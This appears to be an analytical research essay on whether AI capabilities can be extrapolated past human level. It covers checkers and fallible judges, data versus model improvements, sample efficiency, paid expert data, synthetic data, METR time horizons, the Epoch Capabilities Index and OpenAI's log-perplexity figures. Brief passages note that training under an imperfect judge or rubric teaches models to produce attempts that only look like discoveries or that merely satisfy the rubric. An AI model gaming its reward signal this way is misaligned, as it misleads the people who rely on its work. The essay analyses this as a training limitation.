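In August, before the largest of these results, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving things isn't the most important part of mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and then much of algebra, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects the same to happen with proof, leaving mathematicians to ask the right questions and invent new fields.

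He argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions to find the interesting ones by going through them all. More mathematical statements are short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach an interesting one by taking them in order. Judging each one for interest would fail for the same reason. A good mathematician somehow arrives at the few that matter without considering the rest.

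New fields are even rarer, and Ord thinks they have mattered most. The basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry need no advanced mathematics. Somebody could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon with drawings in the sand, but it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI systems can do these things, but he gives a reason for doubt based on how the training works. It relies on checkers, which can verify that a proof is valid but can't judge whether a question is deep. Unless models learn to ask deep questions as a by-product of pretraining or of learning to prove things, it is hard to see how they would learn to do so.

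Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts nearly all of this but replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. He adds that this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies want whatever makes training work better and care little about theory for its own sake. Whether AI research offers such clear tests is a separate question. The mathematics example shows how much a machine can do without the abilities Ord describes, but it doesn't show that machines have or will soon get those abilities, which superintelligence in the broad sense would need.

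Ord may have separated proofs from questions too sharply, though. A long proof depends on many intermediate statements that nobody supplied, and whoever finds the proof has to guess which ones are worth proving. Trial-and-error training can teach this, because a good intermediate question makes the final proof more likely to succeed. But it can't directly reward a question whose value lies outside any problem someone has already set.

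The Riemann proof may provide some evidence. The Lean community expects mathematicians to spend much effort explaining the proof's new ideas. If these include concepts that people want to use elsewhere, Tsvi's first test, about inventing interesting mathematical concepts, will look much closer to being met. Ord's doubt will remain if the 17 million lines are mainly a very long combination of known techniques. Alpöge himself has said the code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

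### Tasks without a cheap check

Mathematics and programming are unusual because answers can be checked quickly and reliably. *SARL* (2026) describes trial-and-error training's dependence on such checks as a bottleneck, since in many fields it is unclear what the right answer is.

Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes too long. Suppose training needs a million attempts and a company can check a thousand at once. Checking them all takes about 17 minutes if each check takes a second, but about 19 years if each check is a week-long experiment.

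In other fields, such as history or management, developers have to rely on a fallible judge, either a person or another model. The judge's mistakes do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a real discovery, and the judge recognises every discovery but also approves 1 per cent of the other attempts. It will approve about eleven attempts, only one of which is a discovery, so training will mostly reinforce attempts that only look like discoveries. If half of the attempts succeeded instead, 99 per cent of those the same judge approved would be good. An imperfect judge can therefore teach a model to do ordinary work well but still be useless for taking it beyond what people know.

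For problems without known answers, *SARL* proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. This may well encourage better reasoning habits, but a well-organised argument can still be wrong.

The remaining hope is transfer, meaning that a model trained on tasks whose results can be checked also gets better at other tasks. Some transfer is plausible, because solving hard mathematics problems requires breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and giving up on approaches that aren't working, and these skills are also useful to a historian or a manager. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models trained by trial and error generalised better than models that had only learned from demonstrations. But that comparison doesn't show how far the improvement extends into fields where nobody can score the results. The lack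 of scores prevents trial-and-error training in those fields and also makes progress in them hard to measure.

Researchers who train such models disagree about how much to expect from trial-and-error training. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a future where AI becomes extremely good at everything people turn into a test or a training environment, but a gap persists between those tasks and real work. He thinks this unlikely because trial-and-error training already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is more struck by a recurring cycle. A new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so of use because their work now depends on the things it does worst. He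 says models' weaknesses include poor judgement and not checking their own work well enough. Models most need to do both well when no checker is available.

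## How much of recent progress depends on data made by people

When no automatic checker can score a model's attempts at a task, developers mostly depend on people for examples or judgements. If better human examples also explain most of the progress so far, progress may slow down on tasks where nobody can write a better example than the model can. Models are bound to reach that point on some tasks before they become superintelligent.

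### Better data against better models

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, to find out whether pretraining had improved because of better data or better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and a public text corpus. They trained small language models using different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 corpus.

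Log-perplexity would have been a poor way to compare these models, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own corpus. Patel and Han instead tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. They expressed the results as compute-efficiency gains:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the computing power needed in training to reach a test score of $s$, measured in FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). A gain of 12 means that the same score now takes a twelfth of the computing power.

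| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Model recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

Patel and Han emphasise that the gain from data was more than three times the gain from models. They also describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But if the gains in efficiency were independent, they should multiply to a factor of about 44, and the combined gain was only about 15.

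This makes it hard to divide up the credit. If each gain was measured with the other ingredient left at its 2019 version, switching to the new data first gives a gain of a factor of 12, and the new recipe then adds a factor of only 1.25. Switching to the new recipe first gives a factor of 3.7, and the new data then add a factor of about 4. Data contributed far more than the recipe in the first case, but only slightly more in the second.

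The experiment was also very small. Its largest runs used $10^{19}$ FLOP, enough to train a model with 300 million weights on about 5.6 billion tokens. The most advanced models train on thousands of times as much text. A small model has little capacity, so bad text harms it more. Many of the inventions since 2019 made it possible to train very large models without the run failing, and small runs can't show that benefit.

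"Better data" may partly mean data that suit these ten benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a newer corpus rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, scored much worse than models trained on the 2019 corpus. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English web prose.

Wider estimates don't settle the question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most software progress might come from better data, but also that much of it might come from a few changes to models that help more at larger scale. Different assumptions can change some of the estimates almost tenfold. Beren Millidge of Zyphra argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress comes from better data. He counted trial-and-error training as partly a data breakthrough, because it began to work only once pretrained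 models were good enough to succeed sometimes. But he also saw signs that model design was starting to matter more, including Muon, a new method of adjusting the weights.

The experiment leaves out everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that these later stages produced nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The experiment also ends just before progress in pretraining sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. We can't tell from the loss alone whether better data or better models caused this.

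### What made the data better

The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of much of the web. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the corpora in between are also selections from Common Crawl.

People wrote nearly all of this text, but not for the models. It improved from year to year because researchers got better at choosing it, not because people got better at writing. The field could keep improving this way without asking experts, such as chemists, to write about their subjects.

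However, selecting the best pages from an archive doesn't improve them, and it leaves less text to train on. If a tenth of the pages are excellent, a perfect filter produces a corpus of only those pages, a tenth of the original size. *A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay on the supply of training data, puts the stock of useful public human text at only about 300 trillion tokens. A model that trains on 100 trillion tokens uses the equivalent of a third of that.

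### How much more a model reads than a person

In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He says the most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. People and models thus differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

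Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. The ratio depends heavily on the model, and even more on what one counts as a person's data:

| What counts as the person's data | Tokens by adulthood | Tokens for the model | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 200 million | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| Language | 200 million | 10 trillion | 50,000 |
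| Language and all the senses | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
| Language and all the senses | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 100 |

The last two rows reflect the objection that children also learn by looking at the world. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that vision provides over 99 per cent of the data the brain gets from the senses, though he says the right way to calculate this is controversial. If he is right, someone blind from birth learns from less than 1 per cent of the usual sensory data. Deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. So the first two rows seem closer to the truth, although no one grows up without any senses.

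Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for people, because the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. (The genome is even smaller than he says, since 3 billion letters at two bits each make less than one gigabyte.) He thinks evolution found good rules for learning, and that each brain then sets its own connections during its lifetime. If so, evolution explains the gap, but AI developers would still have to find rules that good to close it.

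Another objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, perhaps twenty times as many as a frontier model has weights. The Chinchilla law gives the loss of a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training text as

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\alpha$ is about 0.34 and $\beta$ is about 0.28. If developers divide their computing power between size and text in the best way, the term for size is $\beta/\alpha\approx0.82$ times the term for data. The two together are then 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with less text, but only $1.82^{1/0.28}\approx 8.5$ times less. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

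His conclusion holds, but the calculation understates how much data a larger model could save. Developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text per weight as is optimal under the law, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For such a model, the size term is much larger than the data term, so the same formula gives a saving of well over a hundredfold. Part of the gap therefore exists because developers chose to save money. Even a 200-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to 250-fold. The estimated saving is also uncertain, because researchers fitted the law to models far smaller than these.

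Models also learn much more than any one person does, so it is fair to adjust the comparison of how much data each takes in. If a model knows as much as a thousand specialists, ten trillion tokens come to 10 billion per specialist, which is 50 times what a person takes in rather than 50,000 times. Nobody knows the right adjustment, since specialists share a great deal of basic knowledge.

None of these objections explains why it costs so much to teach a model one more skill after pretraining. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, yet developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model a single skill. This contrast seems to me much stronger evidence than the ratio of token counts. The main exception is what a model learns from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Forethought considers this kind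 of learning already far more efficient than training, though it still has some large weaknesses.

### The trade in expert examples

Companies such as Mercor and Surge recruit experts to produce this material. Patel found job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and for consultants to prepare market research. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models in an effort called Project Mercury.

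An expert might write a complete piece of work and explain her reasoning, or write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a model's attempts. For a report on a company takeover, a rubric might give two points for noticing an undisclosed debt and take one off for getting the date of a contract wrong. Another model can then grade the attempts, which makes trial-and-error training possible for work that no simple program can check. But the model being trained learns to satisfy the rubric, which contains only what the expert thought to include.

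*A Stargate for Data* estimates that AI developers pay outside suppliers about 7 billion dollars a year for data, and repeats a rumour that Mercor has revenue of 2 billion dollars and a few million experts under contract. It forecasts that this spending will exceed 100 billion dollars a year by 2030, though it was written to argue for a huge data-collection project. Transformer reports that companies still spend far more on computing power, tens of billions of dollars, but they also use some of that power to generate data, around 20 per cent by one guess.

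Developers would hardly pay this much for data made by people if a model that had mastered mathematics and programming could work out the rest by itself. Their spending is good evidence that the models of 2026 don't generalise far enough to do without such data. It is much weaker evidence that models will always need it, because competing companies buy whatever works soonest.

Epoch AI found that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't see its training settings, so Patel also infers that data must be the main source of progress. This is some evidence, but a competitor could also catch up by reading published research, hiring staff or having the same ideas independently.

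A contributor to the forum discussion *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asks what it would cost to give models as much expert help with every major job as they now get with mathematics and coding. The answer depends on whether models need less help with each new job as they train on more kinds of jobs. If the thousandth job takes as many experts as the tenth, progress across the economy will depend on budgets and recruitment, but if it takes only 10% as many, the shortage will mostly go away on its own. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because the companies disclose little about their training data.

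### The data bottleneck

Transformer's July 2026 article applies the same worry to AI research. Reed told the magazine that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion, because AI research takes many skills that people learn only by practice, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet. Reed thinks a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because it would have nothing to learn from.

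Suppose every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions. Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin using them, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Enough such delays could add several years.

Simulated practice may not remove the need for data made by people. To build a realistic simulation of a messy workplace, a model has to understand the workplace, and for that it may need the data that the simulation was supposed to replace. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI developers. He told Transformer that the supply of human expertise limits how fast the company can build them. For one project it needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there is a limited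 number to hire. He said that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed's argument is mostly about the time it takes to collect what people already know. The slowdown objection is about what happens after that. So far, developers have improved data by bringing it closer to the best human work, whether by filtering web pages or by hiring bankers. Once data reaches that level, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, there is no better human work to collect.

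New inventions have the same drawback. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, there would be no tutorials, and the system might be worse at using its own invention than the old design. It could write tutorials itself, but a few wouldn't be enough, because it needs to see an idea in thousands of contexts to learn it. Forethought calls this disadvantage a paradigm tax.

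Forethought expects these two problems to slow an intelligence explosion but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. One reason is that the data in some fields are already close to the ceiling. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter very much. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress hasn't slowed but doesn't demonstrate it.

### Whether machines could supply the data

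By November, Patel was much less worried about data than he had been in June, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. One of his reasons is that pretraining data improved mainly through better filters and better ways of generating synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. Machine-learning researchers made these improvements without expertise in other fields. Such changes are also easy to test. A researcher trains one small model with the new filter and one without it, then compares their scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that automated researchers should be able to do the same, so data might improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

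This is a good answer to the idea that every improvement in data needs another expert. But his experiment with Han supports the part about filters much better than the part about synthetic data, because they mostly compared different selections of human text and didn't test whether synthetic data could extend a corpus without making models worse. They acknowledge that if it can't, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

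Synthetic data work best where a program can check them. A model can write a million mathematics problems with solutions, and developers can keep the ones that pass. They also use large models to write training text for smaller ones, which is cheap but only passes on what the large model has already learned. Results are weaker without a check. Forethought notes that models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models whose training data include some human text. To exceed human ability, it suggests letting a model think for a long time about each example and then training its successor to produce the same result quickly. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way.

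AlphaGo Zero also shows that a learner needn't be efficient if its data are easy to produce. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a professional playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It learned much less from each game than a person does, but it still became far stronger than any person.

Patel made a similar point about office work in June. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before she could write software, nobody would train her. But a company only has to train a model once. If teaching it a skill costs 100 million dollars and people use that skill in a billion sessions, the training costs ten cents a session. This works for tasks that many people need done and that somebody can demonstrate or check. It doesn't help with a task that nobody has managed yet, unless the model can practise it without much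 time or expense. A model can practise formal proofs that way, but not running a company for thirty years.

Where practice is expensive, the optimists' case requires AI that learns about as efficiently as a person, and so gets much more out of the same real data. Forethought points out that if a thousand people in one job recorded their work for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, since AI suppliers currently win their business by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects high prices for the data and competition to overcome most of that reluctance.

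AI researchers, human or automated, could use digital tasks alone to search for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games, and the transformer, invented for text, also works for images and sound. A learning algorithm that did well on many unfamiliar digital tasks would probably also do well on physical ones. Reed would still object that some of the data don't exist in any quantity, and he doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding new approaches. Patel thought in June that it was unclear whether training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and Forethought is unsure too, so there isn't yet a trend from which to estimate when models will learn as efficiently as people.

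## Whether trend lines can be extended past human level

Researchers have measured trends in the length of tasks that models can finish, their test scores and how well they predict text. Forecasters often extend these trends past the level of the best people.

A good fit doesn't settle whether that works. Suppose that one ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Another also starts at 1 and at first grows almost as fast, but it slows down as it nears a ceiling of 100. After $t$ years it stands at

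$$\frac{100}{1+99\times2^{-t}}$$

The last column of the table shows the same kind of growth with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three years the curves differ by less than 7 per cent, so a researcher whose measurements could be off by 10 per cent couldn't tell them apart. After ten years the ability without a ceiling stands at 1,024, and the one with a ceiling of 100 stands at about 91. If the best people are at 50, the first ability passes them after 5.6 years and the second after 6.6. A researcher who saw machines overtake people in both abilities still couldn't tell from this that the second can never be more than twice as good as the best people's.

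Some trends do continue past human level, as chess ratings did. Programs passed the best human players in 2006, and extending the trend from then would have predicted the 2020 ratings nearly correctly. But Elo ratings are based on results against other players, which can be programs, so the scale still works for programs that are better than any person. The usual measures of language models depend much more on people.

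### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The model's time horizon is $h$, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

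| Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

METR later estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around the start of 2029, and a 40-year career about two years later.

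The recent values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Lee points out that the apparent speed-up in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable when measured with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

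Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a horizon at 50 per cent shows little about reliability, and that nobody has one for 95 or 99 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80 per cent. A curve through 16 hours at 50 per cent and 4 hours at 80 has $\beta=1$. If the curve kept that shape, the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95 per cent and 10 minutes at 99. These estimates are rough because a few mislabelled or broken tasks would change them a lot. The horizon at 80 per cent has grown at a similar rate to the one at 50, so a stricter standard lowers the trend line without making it much flatter.

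The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences: software can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes heavily. Naam looked at tasks that staff at AI companies had actually given to models. The models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he allowed for impossible requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

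Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the estimates by ten still leaves them three or four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is a serious reason for caution about extending the METR line to ordinary research, although staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

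Some of the growth may have come from a one-time change. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, from around the time of GPT-5, suggests that horizons grew faster because developers were quickly raising the computing power for trial-and-error training to the level they used for pretraining. Once it reached that level, computing power for trial-and-error training could grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post estimates that the effect would put horizons less than a year ahead of the older trend. Horizons kept growing fast into 2026, which counts somewhat against an early end to the effect, but the wide uncertainty intervals make it hard to say how much.

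Even with better tasks, time horizons would be measured in the hours a skilled person needs, and a task that no person can do has no such number. If a mathematical problem has been open for 150 years, nobody knows how much human work it would take, or whether any amount would be enough. METR could ask experts to guess how long such a task would take, but their guesses would then determine the trend. A horizon of 40 years would mean that a model could do what a skilled person does in a career. Enough copies of that model, running fast enough, would be close to Bostrom's speed or collective superintelligence. But the trend line can't be extended to quality superintelligence, because the scale has no values for it.

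### Test scores and the index made from them

Most benchmarks have a simpler limit, which is that scores can't exceed 100 per cent. If the best model's score on an exam rises from 40 to 65 to 90 per cent, it can't rise by another 25 points. People wrote the questions and the answers, so a model can at most agree with them every time. It can even lose marks by being more accurate than they were. If 3 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 97.

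The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that the trend can continue after models have mastered some of them. It gives each model $m$ an ability $c_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $a_b$. It then chooses the numbers that best fit the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(c_m-d_b)}}$$

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Successive one-unit gains in ability raise its score to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent. Because equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score, the index has to rely on harder benchmarks once models are near the top of one.

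Epoch AI set the ECI scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 per cent more intelligence than 130. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI points to IQ points. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the statistical model determines the spacing. A straight line on the ECI scale shows steady progress as its formula defines it, but the line might curve under another reasonable formula.

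On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has trended upward by about 14 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. Fourteen points a year would then mean that the time horizon doubles about every four months, which is close to what METR measured.

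The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the two measures could share the same distortion. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three measures sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived, but a single straight line best fits a fourth, WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their trial-and-error training on such conditions. So the faster progress may be real but limited to the kinds of task on which developers train.

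The index also stops being useful somewhere above the level of the best people. Its formula can't assign a finite ability to a model that answers every question on every benchmark correctly. Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks as long as somebody can write questions with reliable answers. Beyond that, it would need unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, as is possible for some of the mathematics that AI systems solved in 2026. Solving such a problem shows that a system has surpassed people at something, but nobody knows beforehand how much harder one problem is than another, so the results don't extend the trend line in an obvious way.

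### OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity

Log-perplexity needs no answer key and no human timings, only text that a model hasn't seen. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. On 22 November 2026, it published the results for its models since GPT-3.5, with an essay in which Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. OpenAI and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* connect these levels with abilities:

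| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model of 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 | solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

Small differences per token add up over a text. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over 100 tokens, so the newer model gives the actual code a probability about three million ($e^{15}$) times as high as GPT-4 does.

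Pachocki argues that new abilities have mostly come from lowering log-perplexity, even though developers didn't know which ability would arrive at which level. He extrapolates from mathematics, where answers to long-standing questions came one after another once OpenAI had a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, and thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt this account, but notes that lower log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

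The measure also leaves out gains made outside pretraining. In the list of weaknesses that Mint reproduces, Pachocki's main example is step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity. The graph is nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, although time horizons grew from minutes to hours over the same period.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR on 24 November, fitted two straight lines to the graph. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears on the graph. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the same data as overdue confirmation from a closed company that pretraining still improves.

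From 0.76, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach zero in less than five years, and a model at zero would predict with certainty every token of code it had never seen. The fast line must therefore flatten before then, and exactly when depends on what caused the speed-up.

### Why the fall sped up

According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

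gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, gives a more specific version of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its problems, the company could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and use the computing power it had accumulated. The next large model followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a big training run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR's post for leaving it out.

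If gw is right, each slope is misleading on its own. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of 0.043 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one. A forecast from the fast line would mistake the release of a backlog of improvements for the rate at which new ones are made. But if automated research caused much of the change, progress could stay fast or speed up further. The loss figures so far fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two. A year or two without another backlog would help to distinguish them.

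According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. Mowshowitz also mentions that the software OpenAI uses to split text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. If the new software split the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, a later model with GPT-4's average loss of 0.91 per token would have a total loss 10 per cent lower than GPT-4's, but the graph would show no progress.

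An error of this kind could make the years before 2026 look too flat, and so make the bend look too sharp. It couldn't produce the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed the software again. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested a fix, which is to report bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss on the text}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

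The number of bytes doesn't depend on how a company splits its text.

Loss also depends on the choice of test text, which is why Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, didn't use it to compare their models. OpenAI's training data have also changed since 2022, so part of the fall may come from training on more text like the test set. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that scores near 0.8 aren't peculiar to OpenAI's models, but Microsoft had access to the test set, and both results come from that one set of code.

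In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It also falls over time, so the fall is probably not an artefact of OpenAI's measurements. A bend is easier to get wrong than a fall, because it depends on a few models and on where the new line starts. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay shows how much this can matter by redrawing METR's graph of Anthropic's own capability index. METR had used that index in estimating that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Fitting only the largest models, dprkay got a sudden jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

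The fall in 2026 is probably real. It is much less certain how sharp the bend was and what caused it, and a forecaster would need to know both.

### What a falling loss predicts

Researchers have a formula for loss that takes the ceiling problem into account. In its simplest form,

$$L=E+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to earlier models, and $E$ is the floor, the average loss that no model can avoid. If $\alpha$ is 0.15, about what the Chinchilla law implies, multiplying the computing power by 100 halves the distance to the floor.

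Nobody knows the floor for the loss on OpenAI's code, and small differences in the data would greatly change an estimate of it. The next table uses invented figures. In each column, a developer measures a loss of 0.90, then 0.70 after using 100 times as much computing power, but the floor differs from column to column.

| Computing power | Loss if the floor is 0.3 | Loss if the floor is 0.5 | Loss if the floor is 0.6 |
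| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

As in the two-curve problem, the middle measurement differs by only 0.02 between the highest and lowest floors, but a developer with a million times the computing power would get quite different results depending on the floor. The formula also assumes that methods and data stay the same. Better ones change $A$, and perhaps $\alpha$, so a line fitted to past models doesn't account for future inventions.

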